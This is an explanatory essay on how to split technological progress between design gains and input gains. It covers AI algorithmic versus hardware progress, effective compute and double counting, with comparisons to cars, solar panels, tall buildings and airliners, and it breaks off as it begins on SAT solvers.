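# Algorithmic progress and hardware progress: how design and inputs each advance a technology, and what the split means for AI

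## Design progress and input-driven progress

A technology can advance because people find a better design for it, or because something it depends on becomes better, cheaper or more plentiful. Cars go faster with sleeker bodies or stronger engines. Jeffrey Heninger set out this distinction in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published in December 2023 by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of artificial intelligence. He observed that many technologies have one extremely important input, such as engines for vehicles and steel for large structures. For AI he named GPUs and TPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic behind modern AI systems. In AI, progress from better design is called *algorithmic progress*, and progress from the input is called *hardware progress*.

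Heninger used the distinction to consider what might happen if a government banned AI progress for some years and then lifted the ban. Chips would have kept improving in the meantime, and AI might then improve rapidly by using them. An *overhang* is the gap between what a technology achieves now and what it could quickly achieve with inputs already available. Heninger deliberately left "progress" and "input" vague to include as many historical parallels as he could, but dividing the credit between design and inputs requires firmer definitions.

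A *measure of progress* is a number that tracks how good or cheap a technology is, such as average cost, total output, or something specific to the technology, like a car's top speed. A *critical input* is something that a technology uses, that is made largely outside it, and that strongly affects its performance or cost. Heninger would include even a society's general industrial capacity. *Design progress* is improvement that gets more out of the same input. *Input-driven progress* comes from an input that is better, cheaper or used in greater quantity. For example, a racing team that adds a second engine of the same type to its car has made input-driven progress, even though no engine has improved. People dispute how to classify particular improvements, since many carmakers build their own engines.

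The split between design and inputs also depends on how progress is measured. About half of the mechanical work of a car's engine goes into overcoming air resistance and the rolling resistance of the tyres, according to the University of Chicago lecture notes *Air resistance and rolling resistance losses* (2014). A sleeker body therefore improves fuel economy a good deal and also raises top speed, while extra horsepower helps only with top speed.

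### A car's top speed

A moving car runs into still air and speeds it up, and the energy for that comes from the engine. Each second the car meets an amount of air proportional to its speed, and it gives each kilogram of that air an energy proportional to the square of its speed. The power that drag absorbs therefore rises with the cube of speed:

drag power = ½ × air density × drag area × speed³

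Drag area is the car's frontal area multiplied by a drag coefficient, a number that depends on its shape. The University of Chicago notes give a Hummer H2 a coefficient of about 0.6 and a Porsche Boxster about 0.3, so going from a boxy car to a sleek one of the same frontal area halves the drag area. A car reaches its top speed when drag absorbs all the power the engine can deliver and none remains for acceleration. Setting drag power equal to engine power and solving for speed gives:

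top speed = cube root of [2 × engine power ÷ (air density × drag area)]

Engine power is the input here, and drag area is a matter of design.

The formula ignores rolling resistance, which absorbs power in proportion to speed rather than to its cube. This is a fair simplification for a fast car. The National Academies' *Relationship between Power and Performance* lists values for a typical mid-size car: a weight of 3,500 pounds, a drag coefficient of 0.30 and a frontal area of 25 square feet. With those values, drag is a little over three times the rolling resistance at 60 mph (97 km/h) and about seventeen times at 139 mph (223 km/h).

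The second of those speeds is roughly the car's top speed if its engine delivers 100 kilowatts (about 134 horsepower) to the wheels. A stronger engine or a sleeker body raises it as follows.

| Engine power | Drag area | Power ÷ drag area (start = 1) | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW | 0.70 m² | 1 | 223 km/h |
| 200 kW | 0.70 m² | 2 | 281 km/h |
| 100 kW | 0.35 m² | 2 | 281 km/h |
| 400 kW | 0.70 m² | 4 | 355 km/h |
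| 400 kW | 0.35 m² | 8 | 447 km/h |

Doubling the power raises top speed by 26%, because the cube root of 2 is about 1.26. Halving the drag area has the same effect. Doubling top speed requires an eightfold rise in power divided by drag area. Puma Racing, a car-performance site, gives the usual version of this rule, in which the body stays the same and the engine must supply eight times the power. In the last row of the table, four times the power and half the drag area produce the same eightfold rise.

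Each change's share of that doubling, measured in kilometres per hour, depends on which change comes first, even though the finished car is the same. If the team fits the new engine and then streamlines the body, the engine adds about 131 of the 223 km/h gained, or 59%. If the team streamlines the body first, the same engine adds about 165 km/h, or 74%.

Logarithms remove the problem because they turn multiplication into addition. The ratio of power to drag area rose by a factor of eight, or three doublings. Two came from the engine and one from the body, whichever was improved first, so the engine gets two thirds of the credit and the body one third. Speed depends on the cube root of the ratio, which divides both logarithms by three and doesn't change the shares. In general, a source's *logarithmic share* is the logarithm of the factor it contributed, divided by the logarithm of the whole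 gain.

Alone, the body would have delivered 58 of the extra 223 km/h, which is less than its one-third share suggests. The shares also don't measure cost or difficulty. In this example, halving the drag area conveniently raises speed by 26% with any engine, weak or strong, and the method relies on that.

### Effective compute

An AI model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. In *training*, computers adjust the parameters repeatedly until the model does well on a large body of data. Running the model, or *inference*, means using the finished parameters to answer a question or carry out a task. Both take *compute*, an amount of computation that researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP is a total, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per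 second.

Training a language model takes about six operations for every parameter and every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training data, an approximation that *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) adopts from earlier work. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI from the research group Epoch AI, uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its benchmark, at about $30,000 and 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Ten thousand of these chips would cost about $300 million, not counting buildings, cooling and power, and would finish the training in about a week at full speed. Real training runs are much slower. In a 2020 forecast that Lennart Heim examines in *Transformative AI and Compute*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra assumed about one third of full speed, which would extend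 the training to about three weeks.

A developer trains a model once and can then copy its parameters freely, but each use of the model takes more compute. Compute spent on using a model can partly replace compute spent on training it, and vice versa, because a model that gets more time on a problem, or more attempts at it, often does better. In an illustration in *GATE*, letting a model use a hundred times more compute per task is worth as much as a training run ten times larger. But a task far beyond the model's abilities still requires more training. Most accounts of progress focus on training for this reason, and because training compute largely determines which tasks a model can do at all.

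In this example, compute corresponds to engine power, and the quality of the training method corresponds to drag area. Researchers measure that quality by how much compute the method saves. Ho and colleagues call one algorithm twice as good as another if it achieves the same result with half the compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* similarly defines the *compute-equivalent gain* of a new method as the compute the old method needs to reach a given level of performance divided by the compute the new one needs. If the old method takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the new one takes 10²⁴, the gain is three.

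Multiplying physical compute by this efficiency, with some older method as the reference, gives *effective compute*. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI were already using the idea in 2020. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* they imagined researchers who take the models of 2012 and scale them up until they match newer ones, with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". The compute such researchers would need is the effective compute of the newer model. Physical compute is in turn the money spent multiplied by the computation each dollar buys, so the whole identity has three factors, as Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, writes it:

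effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add, and logarithmic shares work as they did for the car. In an invented example, a laboratory spends four times as much on its largest training run as it did some years before, its chips deliver twice the computation per dollar, and its new methods need half the compute for the same result. Physical compute has risen eightfold and effective compute sixteenfold. The sixteenfold rise is four doublings, two from spending, one from hardware and one from algorithms.

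Heninger's terms, algorithmic progress and hardware progress, have no separate category for spending, which makes a large difference in this example. Algorithms and better chips contributed equally, at one doubling each. But *compute scaling*, meaning all growth in the compute used, contributed three doublings, three times as many as algorithms. Both comparisons are correct. The second matches input-driven progress as defined for the car, which includes adding a second engine as well as using a better one.

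The parallel with the car is incomplete. Effective compute corresponds to power divided by drag area, not to top speed, and no law of physics links effective compute to what a model can do. Researchers rely instead on scaling laws, the experimental finding that a model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve as compute grows. A tenfold rise in effective compute is therefore equivalent to using ten times as much computation with the old methods, but this does not imply that the system is ten times as capable, and it is unclear what that would mean.

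The identity makes two simplifications. First, it uses a single number for algorithmic efficiency, which assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in an enormous one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows this assumption as parallel lines on a graph of capability against compute, and argues that the real lines may well not be parallel. Second, the identity has no term for data. Davidson lists that omission among the limits of his framework, while the Epoch AI essay counts both better data and better algorithms as software.

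Forecasters keep the factors apart because each has its own causes and limits and can stop without the others. AI researchers find better algorithms, chipmakers produce better hardware, and investors decide how much to spend. A new algorithm can raise the value of every chip already in service, as *GATE* assumes, whereas a new chip design helps only as buyers install the new chips. Cotra's forecast, in *Transformative AI and Compute*, capped each factor separately, with limits of a millionfold improvement in computation per dollar by 2100, somewhere between a tenfold and a hundred-thousandfold improvement in algorithms, and spending of about 1% of the largest economy's output. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) allowed for growth in compute to slow as chip production, investment or energy runs short. In an illustrative scenario in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute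 Slowdowns* (2025), which draws on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, such a slowdown delays the arrival of AI that succeeds half the time at month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. Governments could also act on one factor and leave another alone, or restrict both. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and also restrict algorithmic research, since better algorithms would let developers do more and more under the same cap. Under the *AI 2040* proposal, which Forethought also discusses, training runs would instead grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while algorithmic progress slowed.

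## Which improvements count as design and which as input

A cap on training compute, or a forecast that sets separate limits for chips and algorithms, works only if people can tell which improvements count as design and which as input. Often they can, but much of what has improved AI since 2012 is hard to classify, and people can easily count the same gain as both.

### One industry's design is another's input

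In a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) at the National University of Singapore, Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, estimated that a single GPU had become 5,000 times faster at AI arithmetic in 12 years. For a company that trains AI models, the whole speedup is an improvement in an input. But Nvidia also has its own inputs, mainly the manufacturing process, in which factories use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon. Dally credited finer printing with a threefold gain.

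| Source of the gain | Factor | Logarithmic share |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 32 | 41% |
| Instructions that order more work at once | about 13 | 30% |
| Finer manufacturing | 3 | 13% |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 | 8% |
| Two pieces of silicon in one GPU | 2 | 8% |

Dividing the 5,000 by the other factors gives the factor for instructions. On older GPUs, fetching and decoding an instruction took about 20 times as much energy as the multiplication and addition it triggered. Nvidia introduced instructions that each trigger a whole block of arithmetic, and this overhead fell to about 11%. In an earlier breakdown, reported by Merritt in *Heeding Huang's Law*, Dally attributed a factor of 2.5 in a thousandfold gain over ten years to manufacturing, which is also a 13% share. These are Nvidia's accounts of its own work, but they leave little doubt that most of this "input"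 gain counted as design for the people who made it.

Economists faced the same problem with the computers of the 1990s, whose makers bought their chips from other firms. In *The Role of Semiconductor Inputs in IT Hardware Price Decline* (2001), Aizcorbe, Flamm and Khurshid multiplied the fall in chip prices by chips' share of computer makers' variable costs, which they estimated at 30 to 45%. They found that chips accounted for roughly 40 to 59% of the fall in computer prices in 1998. The remainder includes other components, profit margins and the computer makers' own innovations. The result depends heavily on the cost share. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), Kenneth Flamm said that chips would explain about half of the improvement in computers if they made up 15 to 20% of a computer's content, and virtually all of it at 40%.

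### Better, cheaper or more

People use "hardware progress" to mean better chips, cheaper chips or more chips. Dally's talk covered better chips and more chips. He said the compute needed to train a leading model grew about ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2024, with faster GPUs contributing a factor of 5,000 and the use of more GPUs a factor of 2,000. On a logarithmic scale, 53% of that growth came from quality and 47% from quantity. Even the factor of 5,000 includes some quantity, because one of Nvidia's latest GPUs is two large chips joined together.

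Neither figure accounts for price. A 5,000-fold gain in 12 years means that GPU speed roughly doubled every year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) uses an Epoch AI estimate that computation per dollar grows by 30% a year, which compounds to only about 23-fold over 12 years. A chip that is twice as fast and twice as expensive counts as a doubling by the first measure and as no progress by the second. The measures may also differ in what they count as an operation, since multiplying 4-bit numbers takes much less work than multiplying 32-bit numbers. From here on, hardware progress means growth in computation per dollar, and buying more chips counts as spending.

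### Improvements that fit software to chips

To use 2,000 times more chips, engineers have to divide the training data, and often the model as well, among the GPUs, which must keep exchanging results. A chip does no arithmetic while it waits for data. Its *utilisation* is the arithmetic it performs as a share of its theoretical maximum, and keeping that share high takes a great deal of engineering.

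The best-known example is FlashAttention, a way of computing *attention*, the step in which a language model compares each token with others in the text. Ordinary programs write large tables of intermediate results to the GPU's main memory and read them back, which takes longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention splits the calculation into tiles that fit in the small, fast memory on the chip. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), it runs two to three times faster than a standard program and gives exact results. It saves time and money but not FLOP, so a researcher who measured efficiency by counting operations would see no improvement.

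FlashAttention is also hard to separate from the chips it runs on. Its third version gains speed from 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, a gain unavailable on older Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia's Blackwell chips then doubled the speed of matrix multiplication, but the circuits that compute exponentials, which attention also needs, improved more slowly. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the exponentials became a bottleneck, and a fourth version had to replace the dedicated circuits with polynomial approximations. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) later raised average speed on the same chips by another 7%, in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*.

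Byrnes puts such work in its own category, "optimizations", separate from improvements to the learning method, techniques that let models handle long texts, better data, and changes that bring new abilities. His main concern about optimizations is that people count them twice.

In his first example, an AI company trains at 60% utilisation. It buys more chips, and problems with the connections between them reduce utilisation to 40%. Its engineers then find clever ways to bring it back to 60%, and they might well report a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. To see the difficulty, suppose the company had 100 units of peak capacity and bought another 100.

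| Stage | Peak capacity | Utilisation | Useful computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| After the purchase | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| After the engineers' work | 200 | 60% | 120 |

Useful computation has doubled, from 60 to 120. An analyst who counts twice as many chips and also accepts the engineers' figure of 1.5 will multiply the two and wrongly conclude that it has tripled. One way to avoid the error is to credit the chips with the full doubling and the engineers with nothing, as Byrnes prefers. Another, equally consistent, is to credit the chips with the step from 60 to 80, a factor of 1.33, and the engineers with the step from 80 to 120. The second split is better for working out what would have happened without the engineers' work.

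In his second example, a company switches to new chips that are fast at arithmetic with shorter numbers, and its staff adapt the training method so that the rounding hardly harms the model. Costs fall by a factor of 1.3. The staff see an algorithmic gain of 1.3, while an outsider who tracks chip specifications sees a hardware gain of 1.3. Multiplying the two counts the same saving twice and gives 1.69. No rule for dividing the credit works well here, because neither the new chips nor the new method would have delivered the saving alone, and whichever came second would get all the credit. The car's engine and body, by contrast, each raised its speed whatever the state of the other.

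There is still a good case for calling this work algorithmic. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes progress in terms of *compute multipliers*. In his example, a twofold multiplier lets a developer reach 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. The multiplier may come from changing the model or from running the same model more efficiently on its hardware, and it makes no difference to the developer which. He writes that companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes of 2 and very occasionally of 10. AI researchers and engineers find them, and without their work a new chip would perform well below its specifications. Some of the gains don't need new chips. Byrnes himself guesses that, on fixed hardware, optimisation could make a hastily written training program 20 times more efficient,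 and could still add a factor of about three many months later.

He objects that these gains have a ceiling. Utilisation can't pass 100%, and a number can't have fewer than one bit. One reader of his essay replied with published utilisation figures that are consistent with this: 30% for an Nvidia system in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM model in 2022 and around 40% for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024. The chips changed completely over those years and the training runs became far larger, so keeping utilisation level probably took a lot of work. But level utilisation can't add to the growth that comes from chips.

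Byrnes suspects that Amodei's guess at the overall rate, about fourfold a year, contains double counting of this kind, though he stresses that he has never trained a language model and is unsure what the figure includes. Amodei may simply mean the fall in the total cost of training a given model, including the savings from better chips. He contrasts his guess with an older, lower figure that he says left out "efficiency and hardware". If so, the figure itself would contain no double counting, but multiplying it by the growth in computation per dollar would count the improvement in chips twice.

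### Training data and new abilities

Data is a bigger problem for the two-way split than optimisation, because it may account for more of the progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that forecasters label all progress that compute can't explain as algorithmic, when much of it comes from better data. He compares Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) with Meta's Llama 2 (2023). He writes that their architecture and training set-up are practically identical, yet Qwen3 is vastly better, mainly because its developers trained it on more text and chose or generated that text to suit the tasks people care about. This is a judgement from experience, which he proposes testing by training old and new model designs on old and new data, with compute held fixed.

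*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment that compared gains from better data with gains from better recipes for building models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experiment took one published recipe and one public collection of text, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute and the newest recipe a 3.7-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, data therefore accounts for about two thirds of the sum of the two gains. The gains overlap, however. Multiplied together they come to 44, but the essay's estimate of the combined gain, 1.57-fold a year, compounds to only about 15 over the six years.

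These models were tiny, trained with hundreds of thousands of times less compute than the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP run in the earlier example. The experimenters think careful selection may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb mediocre text. They also warn against dismissing the recipes, because much research on models has made very large training runs possible, and a small experiment can't measure that benefit. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found estimates of up to threefold for data selection but left them out of their totals as too uncertain.

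The measured benefit of better data also depends on the test. Better data helps a great deal on benchmarks that resemble it, but much less when researchers measure how well a model predicts a fixed body of ordinary text. Byrnes points out that the well-known estimate by Ho and colleagues is based on text prediction, so data may explain little of that figure even if it explains much of the improvement users notice.

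Some data clearly fits the definition of a critical input. AI companies pay doctors and other specialists to write questions and model answers, and Millidge puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two of the firms that organise this work, at about $1 billion each. Selecting data looks more like design. The newest collection in the experiment drew on the same kind of web pages as older ones, but its makers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. When a model generates its own training examples, as Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did by playing Go against itself, the data is a product of the algorithm.

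*Distillation* is harder still to classify. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, instead of on raw text alone. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with only 3% of BERT's training compute. Measured as compute-equivalent gain, this is a more than 30-fold improvement. But somebody had to train BERT first, and the two runs together used 103% of BERT's training compute. Distillation saves compute overall only when the teacher has other uses, or when many people use the small model, which takes less compute to run.

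Distillation can also make gains from compute scaling look like gains in efficiency. Byrnes gives a hypothetical example in which one developer distils an older Claude model into a model with 100 billion parameters, and another distils a newer, better Claude into one with 40 billion. If the two small models perform equally well, the cost of using a model of that quality has fallen by more than half, even though the distillation method hasn't improved. The gain came from a better teacher, and it is input-driven to the extent that the teacher was better because its developer used more compute.

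The compute-equivalent gain of a change is undefined when the old method could not match the new one's result at any realistic scale. Byrnes puts three changes in this class: the training that makes chatbots follow instructions, the ability to process images, and the training of models to reason at length before answering. Amodei likewise treats reasoning as a paradigm shift, separate from compute multipliers. Hernandez and Brown had already written in 2020 that new capabilities generally represent more conceptual progress than later reductions in the compute needed to reproduce them. One of Byrnes's readers objected that reasoning does have an efficiency value, because a small model that reasons can match a larger one that doesn't. That holds for tasks the larger model can do, but harder tasks offer no basis for the comparison.

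### The 600-fold fall in the cost of GPT-2

One case involves all these difficulties. In 2019 OpenAI trained its language model GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later wrote nanochat, a short program for training small language models. In January 2026 nanochat produced a model that beat GPT-2's average score on 22 benchmarks (Karpathy 2026, *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*). Training took three hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips and cost $73, about 600 times less than training GPT-2 in 2019.

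Karpathy credited better hardware, software, algorithms and data without dividing the gain between them. Byrnes suggested factors of 6 from cheaper computation, 5 from learning methods, 2.5 from optimisation and 8 from data. The factor of 6 is the 30% annual trend compounded over seven years. The other three are guesses, which he offered to show that his general account could fit the case, so they aren't independent evidence for it. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 28% of the total gain, and the algorithmic share depends on whether optimisation and data are counted with learning methods.

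| What counts as algorithmic | Factor | Share of the 600-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Learning methods only | 5 | 25% |
| Learning methods and optimisation | 12.5 | 39% |
| Learning methods and data | 40 | 58% |
| Learning methods, optimisation and data | 100 | 72% |

So the same four numbers are consistent with algorithms contributing slightly less than hardware or more than twice as much. Algorithmic progress is 26% a year on the narrowest definition and 93% a year on the widest.

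The boundary between hardware and optimisation is blurred here too. Nanochat uses the third version of FlashAttention on GPUs of the H100's generation but has to use another program on other GPUs, so part of the factor of 2.5 belongs to the program and the chip jointly. The hardware factor of 6 may also be too low. Karpathy's prices are $8 an hour for a TPU and about $3 for an H100, so price alone accounts for a factor of 2.7. A total of 6 would then make the H100 only 2.25 times as fast as the TPU, a chip from several years earlier. If the true hardware factor is larger, the other three factors must be smaller.

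### Choosing the boundary

The boundary between design and input should depend on the question being asked. A workable rule is to pick the input the question is about and imagine that it had never changed. Gains that people could still have made count as design, and the rest count as input. A gain that needed both a change in the input and new design work therefore counts as input, with a note that it also took design work.

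If a government stopped the sale of new AI chips, for example, developers could still improve their learning methods and data, and could tune their software until it came near the maximum performance of the chips they had. In judging the effect of such a ban, these improvements count as design. Efficiency gains from a number format that only the next generation of chips will support count as input, because the ban would prevent them.

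To model a ban on AI research that left chip production alone, we would do the reverse and hold design fixed while letting the input improve. Chips would keep getting better, but nobody would rewrite programs like FlashAttention to suit them. Only the speedup that existing software could get from the new chips would count as input-driven, because any further gain would require engineers to rewrite the software.

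Data needs to be counted separately when the question is about data, such as whether developers will run out of good text or whether a newcomer could catch up using published methods but without a rival's private data. For a forecast of total effective compute, the boundary between design and input can go anywhere, as long as each gain is multiplied in only once.

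## Dividing the credit in solar panels, structures, aircraft and software

After choosing a boundary between design and input, an analyst must measure how much each contributed. This was easy for the car, because one formula links engine power and drag area to top speed. For other technologies, researchers have built a similar formula from cost data, tested every combination of old and new parts, or estimated the input's contribution and credited the rest to design.

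### A cost equation for solar panels

Solar panels cost $29.07 per watt to make in 1980 and $1.08 in 2012, both in 2015 dollars. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, worked out where the fall came from. A panel, or module, contains several dozen solar cells, each made from a wafer, which is a thin slice of purified silicon. The researchers divided the module's cost into silicon, other materials such as glass and metal paste, and factory costs such as labour, electricity and depreciation. They then wrote each part as a product of quantities and prices. For silicon the equation is:

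silicon cost per watt = constant × silicon per unit of wafer area × silicon price ÷ (efficiency × yield)

Efficiency is the share of the energy in sunlight that the module turns into electricity, and yield is the share of production that is free of faults.

Between 1980 and 2001 the silicon cost fell from $10.88 to $0.56 per watt. Logarithms can divide this fall, as they did for the car, because the quantities in the equation multiply. To turn logarithms into dollars, Kavlak and colleagues multiply each one by a representative silicon cost for the period, which is the fall in dollars divided by the fall in the logarithm:

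(10.88 − 0.56) ÷ ln(10.88 ÷ 0.56) = $3.48 per watt

With this weight, the contributions add up to the actual fall. The price of silicon went from $126 to $36 per kilogram, so it contributed:

3.48 × ln(36 ÷ 126) = −$4.36 per watt

The published figure is $4.38, calculated from less rounded data. That is about 18% of the $24.99 fall in the cost of the whole module. The same calculation accounts for the rest of the silicon saving.

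| Change, 1980 to 2001 | From | To | Effect on silicon cost per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon price per kilogram | $126 | $36 | −$4.36 |
| Silicon thickness, including waste | 2.5 mm | 0.83 mm | −$3.82 |
| Module efficiency | 8% | 13% | −$1.69 |
| Yield | 75% | 86% | −$0.48 |

The second row combines two improvements. Manufacturers cut wafers 300 micrometres thick instead of 500, and the share of each silicon ingot that ended up in wafers rose from 20% to 36%.

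Efficiency matters more for the whole module than this table suggests. A more efficient module spreads all its costs, including glass and labour, over more watts, so efficiency enters all three parts of the cost equation. Its weight is therefore about $12.30 instead of $3.48. Efficiency improved only 1.6-fold between 1980 and 2001, but this saved $5.96 per watt, more than the 3.5-fold fall in the price of silicon did.

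The table below divides up the fall of $27.99 per watt from 1980 to 2012. The shares come from Kavlak and colleagues, and the last column applies the definitions of design and input used so far.

| Source of the saving | Share of the fall | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Module efficiency | 23% | Design |
| Silicon usage | 14% | Design |
| Wafer area | 11% | Design |
| Yield | 7% | Design |
| Silicon price | 16% | Input |
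| Cost of other materials | 21% | Mixed |
| Plant size | 11% | Neither |
| Factory costs at a given plant size | −4% | Neither |

Higher efficiency, thinner wafers and fewer rejects are design gains because they get more out of the same silicon. Larger wafers are also a design gain, because some assembly work costs the same for a large cell as for a small one. The price of silicon is the clearest input, since other firms made the silicon and, until about 2000, sold most of it to chipmakers. The cost of other materials reflects both inputs and design, because it depends on their prices and on how much of them a factory uses. For example, factories lowered this cost through design when they recycled the slurry they use to cut wafers.

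Plant size fits neither category. A typical factory grew from 1 megawatt of modules a year in 1980 to 1,000 in 2012, and large factories spread fixed costs over more modules, which saves money even if the module and the price of silicon stay the same. The last row is a correction that makes the model match the recorded costs, and Kavlak and colleagues advise caution in interpreting it. Design therefore accounts for 55% of the fall, or 76% if all the savings on other materials came from design. The input accounts for 16% to 37%.

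These are shares of the fall in dollars, 89% of which came before 2001. The later years count for much more when the fall is measured proportionally, because costs fell sevenfold up to 2001 and almost fourfold afterwards. Plant size accounted for 8% of the fall in the first period and 36% in the second. If we weight the two periods by the logarithm of their falls, plant size rises from 11% to about 19% of the total, about the same as efficiency's share.

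By contrast, cheaper silicon accounted for less of the fall in module cost over time, 18% in the first period and 3% in the second. By 2001 silicon made up only 14% of a module's cost, so even free silicon could have reduced the cost by at most 14%. Silicon's share also depends on when the study ends. Silicon prices surged during a shortage between 2005 and 2008, so a study ending in those years would have attributed less of the fall to silicon prices, or none.

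The choice of cost model makes an even larger difference. In 2006, Nemet attributed 46% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2001 to plant size, while Kavlak and colleagues later attributed only 8% to it for the same years. Nemet assumed that all costs depend on plant size and left out materials other than silicon. Kavlak and colleagues let plant size affect only factory costs. Their model is more detailed and probably more accurate.

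An explicit equation helps prevent double counting. Engineers often measure silicon use in grams per watt, which falls when wafers become thinner or cells become more efficient. An analyst who credits efficiency with its full saving and then adds the fall in grams per watt counts part of the saving twice. It is the same mistake to credit one speedup to both a chip's faster arithmetic and the training method that uses it.

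A variable's share doesn't show why the variable changed, so Kavlak and colleagues examine the causes separately. They attribute most of the gains in efficiency, wafer area and silicon usage to research and development, and the gains in yield to practice on the factory floor. Research was the most important cause over the whole period, but economies of scale were nearly as important after 2001. Policies that enlarged the market for solar power contributed by leading to larger factories and encouraging private research.

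### Towers and airliners

In a tall building the critical input is steel, and a better grade of steel may contribute nothing. A tower in the wind bends like a pole fixed in the ground, and engineers have to keep it from swaying too far. Its resistance to bending is:

stiffness = elasticity of the steel × sum over all columns of (cross-section × distance from the centre line²)

Conventional frames spread their columns across the whole floor. In the 1960s engineers began to build *framed tubes*, in which closely spaced columns around the outside, joined by deep beams, act together like the wall of a hollow tube. A column 20 metres from the centre line adds four times as much stiffness as the same column at 10 metres. In the ideal case, doubling the columns' distance from the centre line therefore gives the same stiffness with a quarter of the steel. The real saving in steel per square metre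 of floor is smaller, because the beams between the columns flex and the columns must also carry the building's weight.

Stronger steel doesn't help with sway, because structural steels of different strengths are almost equally stiff. When sway determines how much steel a tower needs, any saving in steel therefore comes from design. But where columns are sized by the weight they carry, steel that is 50% stronger can save up to a third of the material in them.

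For airliners the physics is closer to that of the car. An aircraft in level flight needs thrust equal to its drag, so its fuel use is roughly:

fuel per passenger-kilometre = fuel per unit of thrust × weight ÷ (speed × lift-to-drag ratio × number of passengers)

The first factor describes the engine. Lift-to-drag ratio and weight depend mostly on the airframe, meaning the aircraft without its engines. Aircraft manufacturers normally buy their engines from other companies, so for them the engine is an input and the airframe is design.

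Ian Waitz of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology co-wrote *Historical and future trends in aircraft performance, cost, and emissions* (Lee, Lukachko and colleagues, 2001), a statistical analysis of data from US airlines. In lecture slides, Waitz (2003) put the fall in the energy that new aircraft use per passenger-kilometre at 60% over 40 years. He credited 57% of the fall to engines, 22% to aerodynamics, 17% to airlines filling more of their seats, and 4% to everything else. If these are logarithmic shares, better engines alone would have cut energy use by about 41% and better aerodynamics alone by about 18%.

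A second published split, in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Trends in Fuel Efficiency, Selected Passenger Jet Planes*, attributes about 70% of the gain to engines, 25% to aerodynamics and 5% to other factors. Engines get a larger share than in Waitz's split almost entirely because this one leaves out fuller planes. If we remove fuller planes from Waitz's figures and rescale the rest, engines get 69%, aerodynamics 27% and other factors 5%. The two splits may come from the same data, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) also attributes most of the gain to engines and the rest to airframes.

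A component can improve a good deal and still receive only a small share of the credit. Waitz found that structural efficiency, the weight of the empty aircraft relative to its maximum take-off weight, had stayed constant, and noted that designers had traded structural improvements for better aerodynamics, quieter and more economical engines, and passenger comfort. Lighter materials did help, but their benefit is credited to aerodynamics or engines, or takes forms that fuel figures don't measure, such as comfort and lower noise.

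The starting year affects the total saving as well as the split. The fuel use of new jets fell by 41% from 1970 to 2019, according to ICCT (2020), a research group on transport policy, with the fastest progress in the 1980s at 2.8% a year. But a Dutch study by Peeters Advies / NLR (2005) concluded that the last airliners with piston engines were as fuel-efficient as the average jet of 2005. An analyst who starts with those aircraft finds almost no saving to divide between engines and airframes, because the later gains mostly offset the fuel efficiency lost when airlines switched to jets for speed.

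Recent airliners still depend heavily on the input, which here is the engine. Most of the new models that manufacturers promote as more efficient are existing aircraft with new engines, according to *The aviation industry and the stall in aircraft innovation* (2025), a briefing from Transport & Environment, which campaigns for cleaner transport.

### A crossed test for logic solvers

With software, researchers can run an old program on a new computer and a new program on an old one and see which does better, without building a model. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did this in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* for *propositional satisfiability*, or SAT. A SAT problem is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and the task is to find values that make the formula true or to establish that none exist. Engineers use programs called SAT solvers to check hardware and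 software designs, among other things.

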